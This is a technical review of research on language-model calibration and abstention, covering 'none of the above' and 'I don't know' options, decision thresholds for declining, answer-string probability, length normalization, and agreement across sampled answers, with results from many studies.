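Models did worse on difficult clinical cases. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer with "none" in cases from a medical journal. With three wrong answers on the list, GPT-5.2 chose "none" about half the time and GPT-4o 30% of the time, while several open models, including every Gemma 3 model in the study, chose it less often than chance. Each additional wrong answer lowered GPT-5.2's rate of choosing "none" three to four times as fast as it lowered the model's accuracy on the original questions. Guo and colleagues interpret the low rates as an active aversion to "none". For GPT-5.2, imperfect judgment of the individual answers could have the same effect. If a model rejected each wrong answer 79% of the time and its errors were independent, it would reject both of two wrong answers 62% of the time and all of three 49% of the time, which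 is close to GPT-5.2's rate.

A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and check whether it is listed. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from ten-option mathematics questions and filtered out ambiguous ones. They told models to write "ABSTAIN" if no listed option was valid, rather than printing "none" as an option, and said that wrong choices would lose points. The last column covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run.

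| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Chose a wrong option after removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78% | 46% |

On questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong choices rose to 42%. Changing the penalty for a wrong choice made little difference. Explicitly telling models that there might be no valid option helped much more, and cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 31% to 9%. Models therefore make wrong choices partly because they assume a right answer must be present, but some wrong choices remain even with this instruction.

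The bias against "none" has reversed in some of the strongest models. Eltahir and colleagues added "none of these" to questions about long passages and removed the right answer from 40% of them. The models answered with little or no written reasoning. The last column is calculated from the two error rates.

| Model | Missed "none" when it was right | Chose "none" when it was wrong | Chose "none" overall |
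|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 18% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12% | 27% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 34% | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 11% | 26% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.6 Flash chose "none of the above" too often, while Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-32B chose it too rarely. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it at exactly the right overall rate but missed it on about a quarter of the questions where it was correct.

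## What happens when "I don't know" is an option

A researcher can mark "none of the above" right or wrong because it is a claim about the listed answers. "I don't know" is a claim about the model, and whether to choose it depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on confidence. If a model is 60% sure that Australia's capital is Canberra, and Canberra is listed, "none of the above" is the wrong choice, but "I don't know" could be sensible when a mistake would have serious consequences.

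### When declining pays

The cut-off that Plaut and colleagues used for declining is a special case of a more general rule. Suppose a right answer earns $\alpha$ points, a wrong one costs $\beta$ and declining earns $\gamma$. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ should answer when

$$p\alpha - (1 - p)\beta > \gamma, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = c$ and $\gamma = 0$, this is their cut-off of $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.75 for $c = 3$. Ordinary benchmarks don't penalize errors, so the threshold is 0 and a model should always guess. On a four-option question, blind guessing scores worse on average than abstaining only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a third of a point.

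Two models with identical confidence can decline to answer at very different rates because their thresholds for declining differ, so the rate alone is a poor measure of self-assessment. It is more useful to compare how often a model declines questions it would have got right with how often it declines questions it would have got wrong. To find out what it would have answered, researchers ask the same questions without the "I don't know" option or require a guess after the model declines.

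### Confidence and the decision to decline

The most detailed evidence that models use their confidence in this way comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They took SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and had a model write three distractors for each: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. The experiment had four phases, with GPT-4o as the main model:

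1. The model answered 1,000 questions with no way to decline. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and applied temperature scaling.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option for declining.
3. The researchers changed the internal state of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to see whether this changed how often it declined.
4. They told each model to decline whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

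GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it declined in the second. When confidence was 0.1 higher, the probability of declining was about 12 percentage points lower. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia.

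Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%. By the rule above, it acted as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3.3 points. This estimate depends on the statistical model, since their coefficients for confidence alone give a threshold of about 56%, or a penalty of 1.3 points.

By declining some questions, GPT-4o raised its accuracy on those it answered from 63.7% to only 69.1%. Assuming it would otherwise have repeated its first-phase answers, it declined 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for its first-phase confidence, which should have allowed much better selection. That figure may be too high, since they report two different values for Gemma, 0.81 and 0.62. Even so, confidence clearly influenced which questions GPT-4o declined, but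 did not make it very selective.

They also showed each model its first-phase answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the option probabilities did. But in all four models, adding the ratings to the option probabilities improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer. The decision to decline therefore seems to depend on more than the probabilities of the listed answers.

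### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

The third phase used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal state while it processes a question. To find the pattern, Kumaran and colleagues selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, Gemma strongly preferred its answer over declining to answer, and on the other 25 its preference was weak. The researchers subtracted the average internal state for the weak-preference questions from the average for the strong-preference questions, then added or subtracted this difference as Gemma processed 500 new questions.

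Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. In the paper's analysis, about two thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the "I don't know" option and the real answers. Another quarter came from a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence.

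This shows that the pattern controls whether the model declines. It is weaker evidence that the pattern represents the model's confidence in being right, because the researchers chose the questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the decline option. The pattern may partly make the model more or less likely to choose the decline option regardless of its confidence. Accuracy also changed little. Under the strongest push toward low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59% of those right. Under the strongest push toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got about 51% of the additional questions right.

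### How much depends on the prompt

In the fourth phase, GPT-4o declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but it didn't follow the threshold closely. When its calibrated confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer. Accuracy on the answered questions rose by only about 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the threshold.

Gemma hardly reacted to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, declining fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase, compared with 27% to 82% for the four remaining models. The link between confidence and declining therefore holds for models and prompts that produce enough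 declining to study. Other models, like Llama, may rarely decline even when they have the option.

The second-phase prompt also mixed "I don't know" with "none of the above". It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, and an instruction to choose option 5 unless an answer was clearly correct. This may have inflated the 56.6%, but it can't explain the main result. In the fourth phase, the prompt had no such warning and option 5 meant asking a better-informed model for advice, yet first-phase confidence still strongly predicted when GPT-4o declined.

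### When "Unknown" is a claim about the question

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue against treating declining to answer as a sign of uncertainty. In the 2026 revision, they asked three models whether a hypothesis was true or false given a list of facts, using questions from two logic datasets, FLD and FOLIO. They repeated the questions with "Unknown" as a third option, and made the same comparison with four-option questions from other benchmarks. The models reasoned in writing before answering. The table includes LogiQA, the hardest of the four-option benchmarks.

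| Model | Questions | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LogiQA | 73.4% | 69.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | LogiQA | 50.6% | 50.2% | 5.6% |
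| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | LogiQA | 69.7% | 68.1% | 7.4% |

Adding an "Unknown" option to the true/false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Across all four-option questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed how often the models declined to answer by at most 6.2 points, and one reply described "Cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option can lead models to decline, whatever its label. They also warn that the figures may not apply to the public versions of these models, because the tested versions ran on a partner company's servers and performed very differently.

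The random words had some meaning in context. In both logic datasets, "Unknown" is the label for hypotheses that the facts neither prove nor disprove. The researchers left such questions out of the main test, but they still changed the prompt when they added the third option. For FLD, they asked whether the hypothesis was true, false or undetermined, even when the third option was "Triangular", so a model could easily infer what that word stood for.

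On these questions, then, "Unknown" is closer to "none of the above" than to "I don't know". This would explain why the models, when asked for their reasons, called the question itself unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Ling and colleagues treat these replies as a failure of self-knowledge, since the questions had answers. But a model would give the same reason if it took "Unknown" to mean "the facts don't settle this" and had overlooked a step.

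One of their own examples fits this reading. Jack is either a human or a phone, and the facts imply that he is human, so the hypothesis that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned only that the facts didn't require Jack to be a phone, and answered "Uncertain", the FOLIO version of "Unknown". The researchers say that its reasoning matched the label "false" and that only the final answer was wrong. But failing to prove a hypothesis is different from disproving it, so the answer followed from the incomplete reasoning.

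The four-option prompts listed "Unknown" as option E, with no mention of undetermined questions. GPT-5.4-nano chose it for 5.6% of the LogiQA questions and answered about 44% of the questions wrongly. The small change in accuracy shows that the option did little harm, but also that the model rarely chose it in place of a wrong answer.

### What the declined questions show

The fall in accuracy is not by itself evidence of unnecessary declining, because true/false questions reward guessing. Accuracy on the logic questions averaged 79.4% without "Unknown". If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, then

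$$k + \frac{1 - k}{2} = 0.794, \qquad \text{so } k \approx 0.59$$

Such a model would drop to 59% accuracy if it declined every question it would otherwise have guessed. With "Unknown" as an option, actual accuracy was 59.5%. Accuracy rose from 79.4% overall to 90.8% on the questions the models answered, so they tended to decline questions they were more likely to get wrong.

Ling and colleagues then required a true-or-false answer to the questions the models had declined. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation suggests that about a third of these answers came from knowledge and the rest from guessing. This result is compatible with real uncertainty, because even a model that correctly estimated its chance of being right at 66% should decline if a wrong answer loses more than about 2 points.

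The 66% may also overstate how often the models could have answered correctly when they first declined. The follow-up message told them to pay more attention and said that the question could be reasoned out, which ruled out "undetermined" and gave them a second attempt. GPT-5.4-nano declined most often on FLD and got only 52.5% of those questions right when forced to answer, so its declining there looks like uncertainty. In other combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on declined questions reached 83.4%, which is harder to explain by uncertainty unless the second attempt helped a great deal.

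Other tests leave both explanations open. The models declined more often when a proof needed more steps, as we would expect if they were uncertain, but they also declined over 20% of some of the easiest problems. When the researchers repeated the declined questions three times, the models declined all three times in 66.1% of cases. This rules out random variation, though a model could be consistently uncertain about the same questions. A separate classifier read the models' reasoning on the declined questions and found the right conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%, so the reasoning doesn't reliably contain a correct answer that the model then withholds.

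Comparing base and chat models gives stronger evidence that training has an effect. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, chat training raised accuracy but also made the models decline more answerable questions. On FLD, the rate of declining rose by roughly one point for each point of accuracy gained. The difference largely disappeared in the 26B and 31B models. Chat training may therefore change small models' threshold for declining as well as their knowledge.

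### Warnings and announced rewards

If models decline to answer based on a threshold, instructions should be able to move that threshold. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 five-option questions from MMLU, PopQA (a trivia benchmark) and a new test on Carnatic music from southern India. One option for each question was "I Don't Know/None of the above", and half the questions had no right answer among the other options.

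The standard prompt showed this option without comment. A second version warned that mistakes could have extremely harmful effects and told the model to choose the option if it had the slightest doubt. A third, more emotional version added that the user would be fined and imprisoned for the model's errors. The table shows four models' results on MMLU without written reasoning, and each cell lists the values for the three prompts in that order.

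| Model | Right when the answer was listed | Declined when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77% → 75% → 76% | 26% → 39% → 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% → 58% → 60% | 2% → 9% → 2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59% → 54% → 59% | 13% → 46% → 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% → 27% → 45% | 19% → 71% → 30% |

The warnings helped GPT-4 Turbo recognize missing answers with almost no loss of accuracy. After the first warning, Mistral 7B declined to answer almost everywhere. Its overall rate implies that it declined 57% of the questions whose right answer was listed, up from 9%. The harsher warning had less effect than the milder one on three of the four models, so stronger wording did not predictably change the threshold for declining. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggled with the longer instructions. Because the single option covered both ignorance and missing answers, we can't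 tell from the experiment which one the models were reporting.

A prompt can also state the payoffs directly. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on free-form PopQA questions, all of which had answers. Using a prompt also called I-CALM, they asked models for a confidence score and gave them five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. They offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. By the general rule, the threshold is $(1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7$. The points appear only in the prompt and are not used in training. After each refusal, the researchers asked for a best guess, so we can see what kinds of questions the models had declined.

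| Model | Prompt | Answered | Wrong among answered | Declined when guess was wrong | Declined when guess was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 33% | 47% | 16% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 50% | 12% |
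| Llama 3 8B | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 69% | 20% |

A simple instruction to admit uncertainty didn't specify how sure the model had to be before answering, and Llama 3 8B declined almost every question. I-CALM made all three models more selective. When GPT-5 mini was forced to guess on the questions it had declined, it got only about 20% right, so most of those refusals prevented an error. But a calibrated model that followed the announced payoffs would answer only when it was more than 70% sure, so fewer than 30% of its answers would be wrong. All three models had error rates above 30% on the questions they answered, Llama by a wide margin.

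More extreme payoffs show that GPT-5 mini was not calculating a threshold. These runs apparently left out the five principles.

| Right | Wrong | Declining | Threshold from the rule | Wrong among answered | Declined when guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 42% | 48% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 45% | 40% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 43% | 47% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 29% | 78% |

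A penalty of 100 points barely changed the model's behaviour, although it should have made the model answer only when it was almost certain. Kim and Jung also found that penalties had little effect when questions had no valid option. A reward of 40 points for declining had a large effect, but the model still answered many questions when declining was always the better choice. Stating payoffs in the prompt can therefore make a model more or less cautious, but the model won't necessarily apply the threshold those payoffs imply.

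### A changed answer as a sign of doubt

Small models may ignore the "I don't know" option, but adding it can still change their answers. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask each question twice, once with its four options and once with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. They keep the model's answer if it is the same both times and treat the question as declined if the answer changes in any way.

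They tested four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. In total, the models chose "I don't know" on only 32 of 1,600 questions. Their answers changed much more often:

| First answer | Questions | Changed to "I don't know" | Changed to another answer | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 956 | 11 | 138 | 807 |
| Wrong | 644 | 21 | 301 | 322 |

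Half of the wrong answers changed, compared with 16% of the right ones. Keeping only the unchanged answers raised accuracy from 60% to 71%, but discarded 149 right answers. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal counted both wrong answers and discarded right ones as failures, the method also did better than a true/false check of the model's own answer and a cut-off based on token probabilities. It helped most where accuracy was low. On CommonsenseQA, where Qwen3 4B was right 86% of the time, it removed three wrong answers and three right ones.

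The words "I don't know" may not matter here. Inserting an option at a random position moves some of the other answers to new letters, and reordering options is enough to change many uncertain answers. The researchers did not test a neutral fifth option or reshuffle the original four, so their method may be a way to check agreement across option orders with less compute. Like that check, it misses wrong answers that don't change, which here were the other half of the wrong answers.

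## What the probability of a free-form answer measures

When a question has no list of options, no single token stands for the answer. Researchers can still measure the probability of the text a model writes, but that is the probability of one exact wording, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. A low probability may reflect low confidence in the answer, or only that there were other ways to phrase it.

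### Length and wording

The answer-string probability $p(y \mid x)$ of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.90, a five-token answer 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. A model that answers in a full sentence therefore looks less confident than one that gives only a name.

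Wording causes a separate problem. Suppose we ask a model who the first US president was, and it can reply in four ways:

| Text | Probability | Person named |
|---|---|---|
| "George Washington" | 0.5 | Washington |
| "Washington" | 0.3 | Washington |
| "President Washington" | 0.1 | Washington |
| "John Adams" | 0.1 | Adams |

The most likely string has a probability of 0.5, but the answer it expresses has a probability of 0.9. If the model is right on 90% of questions like this one, using the string's probability as its confidence makes it look underconfident by 40 points.

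Differences in wording can also put the scores in the wrong order. Asked when Washington took office, the model might write "1789" with a probability of 0.6 and "1788" with 0.4. A year has few other wordings, so "1789" scores higher than "George Washington" at 0.5, although the model is much more confident about the president than about the year. The 0.5 still correctly predicts how often the model will write exactly "George Washington", a frequency that also depends on the text before the answer.

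### What length normalization gives up

The usual correction for length is to take the $L$-th root of the probability of an $L$-token answer, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the inverse of perplexity). *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this an ad hoc solution. One alternative it lists, TokenSAR, gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the answer.

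*MARS* (2024) points out that the normalized scores do not form a probability distribution. If each word in the example is one token, the four strings get 0.71, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.32, which add up to 1.64. The 0.71 is no longer the chance of any event, so there is no reason to expect it to match accuracy.

Normalization also favours phrases whose later words are easy to predict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B sort texts by topic. The model chose short labels such as "Sports" too often with plain string probabilities, and "Business & Finance" too often with normalized ones, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &". For example, if "Sports" has a probability of 0.40 and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.10, 0.99 and 0.99, the product of those three is only 0.098,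 but its cube root, the normalized score, is 0.46, which is higher than the score for "Sports".

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured the effect of length on Llama 3.1 8B in translation, summarization and mathematics. Confidence fell with output length when measured by plain string probability and rose when measured by the normalized score. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so in that task both trends were artefacts. The researchers fitted a straight line to score against length and used each output's distance from the line as its new score.

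In mathematics, however, longer solutions were more often wrong, so length carried information about correctness. *TokUR* (2025) found the same on three sets of mathematics problems, where normalizing for length lowered the AUROC of the log-probability and length alone was a competitive sign of error. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) explains that normalizing amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is only sometimes true. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) argues for the unnormalized log-probability of the most likely output, based on proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities. Neither the normalized nor the unnormalized log-probability solves the problem of competing wordings.

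### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) gave this problem its name in *Surface Form Competition*. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions by calculating the probability of each option's text without showing the models the list of options. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but is not an option, and give "whirlpool bath" less than a wrong option like "puddle". In another example, about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

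Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a neutral lead-in $x_{\text{domain}}$, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.010 after the question and 0.002 after the lead-in, while "whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.004 and 0.00001. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 5 and 400, so the rarer phrase ranks first because the question raised its probability far more. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on five of their benchmarks.

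| Benchmark | String probability | Length-normalized | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction did best on most benchmarks, but it made results worse on ARC Easy and HellaSwag. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that results depend on whether length normalization comes first. On one topic dataset, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false labels) of 93% when they normalized and then divided by a similar baseline, and 1% when they divided without normalizing.

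A score of 400 is not a confidence. In their 2023 study of probability on answer choices, Wiegreffe and colleagues note that turning such ratios into probabilities would require summing over every possible string, including rare ones whose probabilities are unreliable. They also show that the correction introduces a new competition, because it ranks options by how likely the question would be given the answer. An answer that fits many questions therefore gets a lower score.

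They mainly object to the explanation itself. If competing wordings were hiding a model's knowledge, moving probability onto the listed answers should raise accuracy. They compared the total probability on the listed answers with accuracy on MMLU, across prompts with different numbers of worked examples. The rank correlation was −0.84 for GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, the two base models that lost accuracy when the prompt listed the options. For two models with further training, it was 1.00 (FLAN-T5) and 0.98 (text-davinci-003).

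In another comparison, showing the models the options without the question raised the total probability on them from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 points and the total probability by only 3. The models used the options mainly to work out how to word an answer, and used the question to choose among them. Answer-string probability depends on both the wording and the choice, so it can rise without accuracy improving.

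### Adding up the wordings

A more direct repair is to add the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning. If $k$ is a group of such strings, its probability is

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{y \in k} p(y \mid x)$$

This gives Washington 0.9 and Adams 0.1. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers estimate these sums from repeated samples. Sampling agreement measures the largest sum. *Semantic Uncertainty* uses the same groups to calculate semantic entropy, $-\sum_k \pi(k) \ln \pi(k)$, which is higher when a model's answers differ more in meaning. In the example, entropy is 1.17 over the four strings but 0.33 over the two people.

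The shares estimate $\pi(k)$ only at a temperature of 1. If a model splits 60% to 40% between two single-token answers, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to 69% and 31%, so the model looks more confident even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain when agreement should match accuracy. They prove that a model is calibrated over groups of answers if and only if shifting probability towards or away from the leading group, by an amount that depends on that group's share, can't lower the model's prediction error. They conjecture, with partial proofs, that training removes errors a model can easily learn to correct. For written-out answers, the theory requires that the model can roughly predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing.

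They tested this in more than 650 experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and they sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Whether the models replied with a short phrase or a full sentence also made little difference. A full sentence can be worded in many more ways, so the probability of any exact string should be much lower, but how often the sampled answers agreed in meaning was still a good guide to accuracy.

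Calibration often failed in chat models and in base models that reasoned before answering math problems. On grade-school problems, a base model's most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it, so the level of agreement understated how likely the answer was to be right. The theory predicts poor calibration here, because a model that needs to work out an answer can't predict that answer beforehand.

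Nakkiran and colleagues tested that explanation by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. They didn't use the correct answers in this training. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The poorly calibrated cases were the models using reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences.

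The theory also requires questions similar to the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, as a likely exception. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on that benchmark from five samples per question. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58 because models often repeat the same misconception across samples. Classifiers that used the models' internal states reached 0.77 to 0.92.

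### Agreement in commercial models

Researchers can measure sampling agreement without access to token probabilities, so they can use it on commercial models. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement as the model's confidence, calls the resulting calibration error Sem-ECE, and calculates it in two ways. The same-sample version picks the most common answer and measures its share of the same samples. The held-out version picks the answer from one half of the samples and measures its share of the other half.

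The same-sample share is too high on average, because the winning answer has often appeared more in that sample than its probability would predict. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With ten samples, the winner's average share is 0.65. If ten further samples are used to measure that winner's share, the average is 0.55, because the less likely answer sometimes wins. This is below the 0.60 probability of the model's most likely answer, but it is correct on average for the answer the procedure chose. The two shares are nearly equal when one answer has a clear lead, so a gap between them suggests that the leading answers have similar probabilities.

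Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from five commercial models and used GPT-5.4 to group them. The table shows accuracy and held-out ECE on SimpleQA, PopQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | ECE | PopQA accuracy | ECE | HLE accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.179 | 40% | 0.261 | 10% | 0.452 |
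| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.345 | 51% | 0.389 | 21% | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.172 | 51% | 0.307 | 15% | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.349 | 41% | 0.302 | 7% | 0.584 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.512 | 39% | 0.474 | 5% | 0.675 |

The held-out version gave the lower error in all 15 cases, but never by more than 0.02, so nearly all of the error is a real mismatch between agreement and accuracy. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's same-sample confidence averaged 0.835, but its accuracy was 0.482. The difference of 0.353 equals its same-sample ECE, so the whole error was overconfidence. The model often repeated the same wrong answer.

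Difficult questions alone don't explain this, since the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were calibrated on SimpleQA too. The comparison is consistent with the overconfidence they often found in chat models, but it can't isolate the effect of chat training because the two studies used different models.

### Questions with several right answers

Agreement can also be too low when the model knows the subject well. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* gives an example with two questions about headache drugs, each with 18 right answers in 20 samples. The first question is what the active ingredient in Tylenol is. All 18 right answers are acetaminophen, so the confidence is 0.9. The second is to name any over-the-counter headache drug. Six of the right answers are acetaminophen and twelve are ibuprofen, so the confidence in acetaminophen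 is 0.3. Ibuprofen, the most common answer, would get 0.6, which is still well below the 90% of answers that were right.

To measure the effect, the researchers built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Many follow a template such as "name one person who received this award between these years", where a wider range of years allows more answers. These are the results for the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B:

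| Right answers | Accuracy | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

Agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. Agreement fell by 15.4 points in the 70B version but only 5.6 in the 8B version. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's broader knowledge, which lets it alternate among more correct answers.

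Their repair adds up the string probabilities of all the sampled answers, regardless of what they mean. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, it reached an AUROC of 0.77, slightly better than the 0.75 for agreement. But a model that wrote "Sydney" half the time and "Canberra" the other half would get a score of 1, even though the answers contradict each other. The score seems to measure whether a model has a few strong candidate answers, which often, but not always, means that it knows the right one.

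Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared 16 methods on 539 matched sets of questions. In each set, one version of the question had a single right answer and another accepted any of several, such as either main faction in the English Civil War. Every method ranked answers less well when several were right. Averaged over five models, the prediction rejection ratio fell from 0.58 to 0.42 for string probability and from 0.51 to 0.39 for agreement. Deliberately vague questions caused the opposite failure, in which a model can settle on one reading and repeat the same answer when it should ask what the user means.

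### How much of the error is in the measurement

On MACE questions with one right answer, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48% of the time, but its confidence averaged 78% when calculated from perplexity and 51% when calculated from agreement. The model and its accuracy were the same in both cases, so the 27-point difference comes entirely from how the researchers calculated confidence. Because average agreement was close to accuracy, the model's distribution of answers can't have been overconfident by 30 points overall, though it may still be miscalibrated at some levels of confidence.

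The choice of score mattered much less for ranking. On those questions, the perplexity-based score had an AUROC of 0.81 and agreement had 0.80. On the single-answer questions of Goloburda and colleagues, plain string probability did slightly better than agreement. String probability can therefore help find doubtful short answers with a single run, even when it is a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

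For base models that answer ordinary questions directly, most of the poor calibration seems to come from the measurement, since it largely disappears when researchers group answers by meaning. For the commercial models, agreement among each model's answers on SimpleQA, PopQA and HLE exceeded its accuracy by a wide margin even after grouping. Their poor calibration comes mainly from the models themselves, which concentrate their probability on wrong answers, so a better way of adding up the wordings won't remove it.

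## The same questions with and without options

Models often seem to assess their own answers better on questions with lettered options than on free-form ones. But most comparisons use different questions for the two formats, so the lettered ones may be easier. A fairer test is to ask the same model the same questions in both formats.

### Adding three wrong answers

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) ran this test on nine models with three sets of factual questions: all 4,326 from SimpleQA, 2,922 from FaVIQ and 1,000 from TriviaQA. Each model first answered in its own words and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. It then did the same with the right answer and three distractors listed in random order. The second prompt guaranteed that one option was right. GPT-4o-mini wrote the distractors and graded the answers. The options had no letters, so a preference for particular letters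 can't have affected the results, but a preference for certain positions could have.

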